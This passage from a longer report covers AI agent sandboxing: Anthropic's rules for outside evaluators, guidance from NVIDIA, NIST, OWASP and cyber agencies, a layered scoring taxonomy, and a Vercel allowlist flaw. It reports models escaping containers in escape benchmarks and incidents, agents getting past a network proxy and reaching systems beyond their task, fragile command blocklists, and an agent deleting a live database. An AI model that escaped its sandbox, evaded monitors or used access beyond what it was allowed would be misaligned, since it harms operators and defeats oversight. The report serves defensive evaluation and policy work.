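1. The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only permitted connection goes to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator has to verify this configuration before every evaluation. Verification would have caught the open connection at Irregular, provided that someone tested the connection and did not just read the settings. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.
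2. The model attacks the sandbox before the test begins. It first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. A rare escape may not show up in a few attempts, so Anthropic wants evaluators to do this at length.
3. The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution. Agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another one, as Anthropic's research model did.
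4. Every prompt states which targets, actions and networks are within the exercise. It has to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment. A false claim encourages the model to treat whatever it finds as part of the simulation, whereas an instruction still applies if the connection is open by mistake.
5. A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it runs. If the model exceeds those limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

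The fourth rule is easy to follow but weak on its own. In replays of the PyPI incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were within the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps after reading it. The incidents ran for hundreds of steps or more, so an instruction at the start of the prompt could have lost much of its effect by the time the model reached a real system.

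The other rules take time that evaluators may not have. If the checks before a test took one day, they would use a third to a half of the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular usually gets. An AI company that wants the checks done properly has to pay for more staff or wait longer for its results, which delays the release of its model.

Anthropic had to make similar changes to its own evaluations because it had been relying on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also checked transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though none had led to an external breach.

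### Who checks the evaluators?

Anthropic asks evaluators for a commitment, and the evaluators check their own sandboxes. The company has not described any inspection by itself or a third party, any records evaluators must hand over, or any penalty for breaking the rules. In July it promised more rigorous checks on its vendors but gave no details. An evaluator that misunderstands its own network could verify the configuration in good faith and still be wrong, as Anthropic and Irregular both were about Irregular's network.

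Anthropic could deny model access to an evaluator that does not comply. But it needs outside evaluators to make its safety claims credible, and it may not want to lose one shortly before a release. If a company chooses its evaluators, sets their rules and decides whether they follow them, outsiders have little reason to trust the results more than the company's own tests.

METR is the most likely source of an independent account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR can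 read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may give it confidential information. AISI also planned a METR review of its own tests.

METR does not seem to have published findings from the Anthropic investigation yet. Its 5 November report on the company was a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR takes donations, and AI companies do not pay it, although they give it free access to their models. But Anthropic could redact parts of the November report, and the redactions limited the detail METR could give, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A thorough report on the four incidents could settle much of the argument about their causes, but someone would have to inspect evaluators' sandboxes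 regularly to check whether the evaluators follow the new rules.

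## Guidance, scoring schemes and law on agent isolation

Anthropic's rules for evaluators apply to a few testing companies, but NVIDIA, the software-security group OWASP, the US standards agency NIST and several national cyber agencies have written recommendations for a much wider audience. These organisations broadly agree that agents should have as little access as possible. They mostly leave each organisation to check its own sandboxes.

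### What the recommendations ask for

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is the most specific. The chip company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, wrote it for organisations whose developers use coding agents.

NVIDIA's team considers three controls mandatory. The sandbox has to block network access except to known-good destinations, stop the agent from writing outside the project folder, and stop it from changing its own configuration files, including those inside the project. These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, and a malicious file in a shared repository affects everyone who copies the repository. The team therefore wants users to edit configuration files by hand and not be able to approve changes through the agent.

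The other controls are only recommended. They include blocking reads outside the project, running the agent on a separate kernel, and supplying only the credentials a task needs. NVIDIA also recommends putting the whole code editor and its add-ons inside the sandbox, which Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not do. It further recommends limiting which servers a sandboxed program can use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's agent escaped on 20 September through a gap in this kind of filtering.

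Some of this advice would bring back the inconvenience that puts developers off sandboxes. NVIDIA suggests destroying and rebuilding virtual machines regularly, for example weekly, so that old credentials and code don't pile up. Unless the company automates the rebuild, developers have to set up their tools and logins again each time. NVIDIA also wants a fresh approval for every exception, because an attacker can exploit a saved approval, but it warns that people who see many prompts stop reading them. Its solution requires someone to maintain two lists, a precise allowlist that makes exceptions rare and a company-wide list of forbidden actions that no user can approve.

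On 1 May 2026, national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations already use them for riskier or more sensitive tasks than it advises.

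The agencies' examples cover most of the boundaries of a sandbox. In one, an agent that installs updates has write access to all files, which lets it delete the firewall logs when a malicious insider asks. In another, a customer support agent runs in a poorly separated environment, and an attacker who compromises one of its components moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In a third, an organisation reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent, while other agents come to rely on it. The agencies also warn against permanent keys and keys that several agents share. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, they want human approval for high-impact actions.

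In July the Australian Signals Directorate published further advice on using agents for cyber defence. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the agency recommended isolating agents and controlling how they interact with other environments. The agency also suggested having a way to interrupt or halt the agents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

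NIST is still working out its rules for agents. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked the public about the security of agents that can make lasting changes outside their own systems. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed existing security principles still apply but need adapting, and wanted guidance on how to implement them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that commenters most often recommended least privilege combined with isolation and controls on the running agent.

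NIST is preparing a more detailed document. Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, describes a plan to adapt SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. In June 2026, Vaughan (2026), in *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, expected the parts on agents to appear between late 2026 and 2027. He interprets least privilege for a coding agent as limited file access, network restrictions and separate permissions for each tool.

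OWASP's top ten risks for agent applications include unexpected code execution. The blog post *Agent Code Sandbox Design* paraphrases that entry as requiring all model-written code to run in an isolated sandbox with no access to the host.

| Guidance | Written for | Does it bind anyone? | How someone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Organisations that use coding agents | No | The organisation tests its own sandboxes |
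| Joint guidance from the cyber agencies | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | No | The organisation reviews itself |
| NIST's planned additions to SP 800-53 | Organisations that deploy AI systems | US federal agencies have to follow the existing catalogue; most companies can choose | An assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests systems |
| OWASP | Teams that build agent applications | No | The team works through a checklist |

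NIST's approach is the most likely to lead assessors to check the sandbox itself, because its existing assessment procedures for SP 800-53 include tests. But assessors can also examine documents and interview staff, which might show only what the organisation believes about its sandbox.

The guidance differs most on containers. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not make it mandatory. Cognition, the maker of Devin, urged NIST to favour virtual machines. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that treats a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. A company that uses ordinary containers alone could therefore meet NVIDIA's mandatory controls and still fall short of the British advice.

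### Seven scores for one sandbox

None of these documents gives a company a way to compare two sandboxes. In March 2026, a developer who blogs as georgebuilds published *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an attempt to provide one. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4.

- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the program inside can get around the limit, for instance by ignoring a setting.
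- 2 means that separate software enforces the limit, and the sandbox's operator can still change it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to protect is not inside the sandbox at all, or that hardware separates it from the agent.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine the control is. A switch for the whole network gets 1, a list of destinations gets 2, and rules that inspect each request get 3.

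Suppose the developer with the web shop runs an agent in an ordinary container on a laptop, a fairly typical set-up. Under the project's scoring instructions, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, this set-up would receive the following strengths.

| Layer | The web shop's set-up | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computation | A container that shares the laptop's kernel | 2 |
| 2. Resource limits | The kernel caps memory and processor use | 3 |
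| 3. Files | The agent sees only the project folder | 2 |
| 4. Network | A setting directs programs to a proxy with an allowlist, but they can ignore it | 1 |
| 5. Credentials | The container receives all the developer's tokens | 0 |
| 6. Actions | A list blocks some dangerous commands | 1 |
| 7. Records | A log lists every command | 2 |

The file limit would normally score 3, but the limit depends on the container. An agent that escaped the container would escape the file limit too, so under the instructions the limit can't score higher than the container. The memory cap can keep its score of 3 because the host enforces it from outside the container.

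The command list scores only 1 because an agent can often get the same result with a different command. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

The instructions then use the scores to rate seven threats. Data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Only the file layer does here, so the rating is "partial". Protection against deleting data on remote systems requires a score of 2 for both network and actions. This set-up has neither, so the agent could delete the shop's live database, as the agent at PocketOS did.

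### Why the scores don't add up

The seven scores add up to 11 out of a possible 28, but this total is misleading. If the developer replaces the container with a microVM that has its own file system, the scores for the first three layers each rise to 4 and the total rises to 16. The agent can still send every token to a stranger, because the network and credential layers have not changed.

If the developer keeps the container but has the kernel filter the network (3) and holds the credentials in an outside proxy (4), the total is 17. Under the rules, data theft now counts as addressed, though a flaw in the shared kernel could still let the agent escape. The two improvements score almost the same but protect against different things. The second would be more useful in accidents like those at Replit and PocketOS, where no agent broke out of a sandbox.

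The scale only ranks protections, so a 4 is not twice as strong as a 2, and a 3 for record-keeping can't make up for a 0 on credentials. The taxonomy's author lists each product's seven scores separately instead of adding them up. He considers the most common set-up to be a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which he calls "a false sense of security."

The threat ratings are also flawed because they depend on how strong each control is and ignore how fine-grained it is. For example, a strong filter that checks only destinations would have let through the uploads in the Cowork case, but the rules could still count data theft as addressed.

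The taxonomy also recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This assumes that the products work together, which they may not. For example, OpenAI advises turning off Codex's own sandbox in some containers, so the combined score would include a sandbox that was turned off.

A product's published scores also may not reflect the protection on a company's own machines. The scores are based on what a product can do once configured, and the scoring instructions only call for a note if the protection is off by default. Claude Code gets a 3 for computation, files and network, but a developer who never turns on its sandbox has none of that protection. Anthropic's own documentation rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent" and that of virtual machines as excellent only "with correct setup".

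### Is the real problem bad construction?

The chief executive of Coder used the taxonomy to discuss the Hugging Face break-in. He argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that many sandboxes are easy to escape because they are poorly built, and that a properly configured one would have made the incident very different. Coder sells software for running developers' and agents' working environments, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

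He tried to score OpenAI's environment from the public information available when he wrote. He gave the network a 2, and credentials and actions a 0 or 1 each. He could not score computation because OpenAI had described it only as "highly isolated", and he found nothing about resource limits or files. OpenAI's August report describes ordinary containers, which would score 2 for computation. He describes the proxy that the agents got past as a service running in the sandbox, but according to the report it was a separate server that many runs shared.

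The evidence from May to July supports much of his argument, because OpenAI could have used a read-only credential and a disconnected package server, neither of which required new technology. The evidence from October supports it less, because OpenAI's attacking agents got out even after the repairs. OpenAI has concluded that no single control should be assumed fully robust. A "properly configured" sandbox protects against known weaknesses, but agents that are good at hacking can find others. OpenAI also has an interest in this conclusion, because a break-in looks less like negligence if no sandbox is perfect. Most companies, however, run agents that nobody has told to hack, and they have no dedicated attackers testing their sandboxes. They would probably gain more from fixing ordinary mistakes than from preparing for unknown flaws.

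The chief executive also identifies two gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer for what happens after an escape, such as automatic replacement of stolen credentials or a switch that stops the agent. It scores whether logs exist, but not how quickly an alarm reaches a person. Both gaps matter for judging OpenAI's slow response. He proposes automatic shutdown first, then a safety officer at each AI company who can stop a system by hand, and finally an outside body that audits both.

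### What escape tests found

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well models can break out of containers. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. Each puts a model in a container with a known, deliberately added weakness, and the model has to retrieve a file from outside. The researchers tell the model to escape but not which weakness is present. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm.

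Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Tasks at levels 1 and 2, which a specialist would solve in under half an hour, mostly involve configuration mistakes such as a container with too many privileges. In the original study of March 2026, the largest models reliably escaped at these two levels. The two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model solved any task at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

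But within two months the researchers tested newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. In each of its 14 failures, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it while trying to escape. If the model made the planned five attempts at each task, it succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts, or 84%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two-thirds. Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, a summary of the original results, still describes the hardest tasks as unsolved.

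Part of the improvement may come from longer attempts, because the newer models could process 40 times as much text per attempt. The tests also don't show how often agents escape in normal use, because the researchers told the models to escape, planted a weakness in every container and did not monitor the attempts. They did not test whether models can escape from the virtual machine software itself, so the results can't show that a microVM would contain an agent. But the results do show that a company can't rely on an agent failing to notice a known weakness in its container.

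While the researchers were building the benchmark, models found four unintended escape routes. Two used default logins that the researchers had left on the outer machine. If specialists in sandbox escapes can overlook a default login, an ordinary company's platform team probably will too.

At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, researchers also demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor themselves. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, the contest required an attack to work during ordinary use and excluded modes without permission checks. The same review covers 39 papers and finds that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. It also finds that every enforcement method in those papers assumes that the rules being enforced contain no mistakes. A company choosing between sandboxes therefore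 has little independent evidence of which is stronger or how easily each can be misconfigured.

A company can at least test its own set-up. The taxonomy's developers offer a small program that runs inside a sandbox and harmlessly tries to reach files, networks and credentials. They suggest running it automatically after changes, to catch settings that have drifted. The program would probably have caught an open internet connection like the one at Irregular. However, it can mistake some virtual machines for unprotected computers, and it can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox. Most of the taxonomy's published product scores still come from documentation, according to Coder's chief executive.

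### A flaw that a buyer could not see

In October 2026 the security start-up AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how an agent could use the flaw to send data to an address not on the allowlist. The agent contacted an approved server, which then contacted the attacker's server because of how it handled digital certificates. Everything looked normal from the sandbox's side because it never connected to the attacker directly.

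A careful buyer who read the documentation, set up a short allowlist and confirmed that the sandbox blocked forbidden addresses would have had reason to think the network boundary worked. A test like the taxonomy's program would probably also have missed the flaw if it tried only direct connections.

AIR told Smalley that Vercel did not yet know how it would fix the problem. The flaw appeared to be old, and AIR had found no sign that anyone had used it, though it couldn't rule this out. The account is one-sided, because Vercel had not responded to Smalley's request for comment and AIR benefits from attention to such flaws.

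A company using the sandbox can't repair a flaw in its supplier's network filter, but it can reduce what an agent could leak by keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox. The project's source code and data would still be at risk. A company with very sensitive code might therefore turn off all network access for the agent until the supplier fixes the flaw.

### Law and voluntary commitments

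Most published guidance is optional, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Three government measures put more pressure on AI developers, but they may not cover how a sandbox is configured.

In August 2026 the EU sent developers requests about their security practices. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself. Officials could use these powers to check a sandbox's configuration by asking for network rules and test results. If they asked only how a company isolates its agents, they would get the company's own description, which could be as mistaken as OpenAI's safety case for its September training run.

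Illinois requires an audit, which can be stronger than a request for information because someone other than the developer examines the evidence. How much the auditor learns about a sandbox depends on what they check. For example, an auditor who only read the instructions for Irregular's tests would not have found the open internet connection. A yearly audit would also miss most changes to an environment that staff alter every week.

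The White House accord of 29 September is weaker in law because nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The auditor could still be useful if the company lets it test running systems as well as review policies.

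All three measures seem aimed at companies that develop AI models. They would not require the web shop to sandbox its coding agent, or stop an employee from connecting OpenClaw to a work mailbox. The EU's AI Act does place duties on organisations that use AI for certain high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants, but repairing a shop's website would not normally count.

General data protection law is more relevant to such a firm. If the shop handles the personal data of customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including regular testing where appropriate. This applies whether an agent, an employee or an ordinary script can access the data. Regulators could therefore treat a badly configured sandbox as a breach of the law even if the firm had a good written policy. But they can't inspect every small company, so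 they are most likely to examine the shop's settings after it reports a leak.
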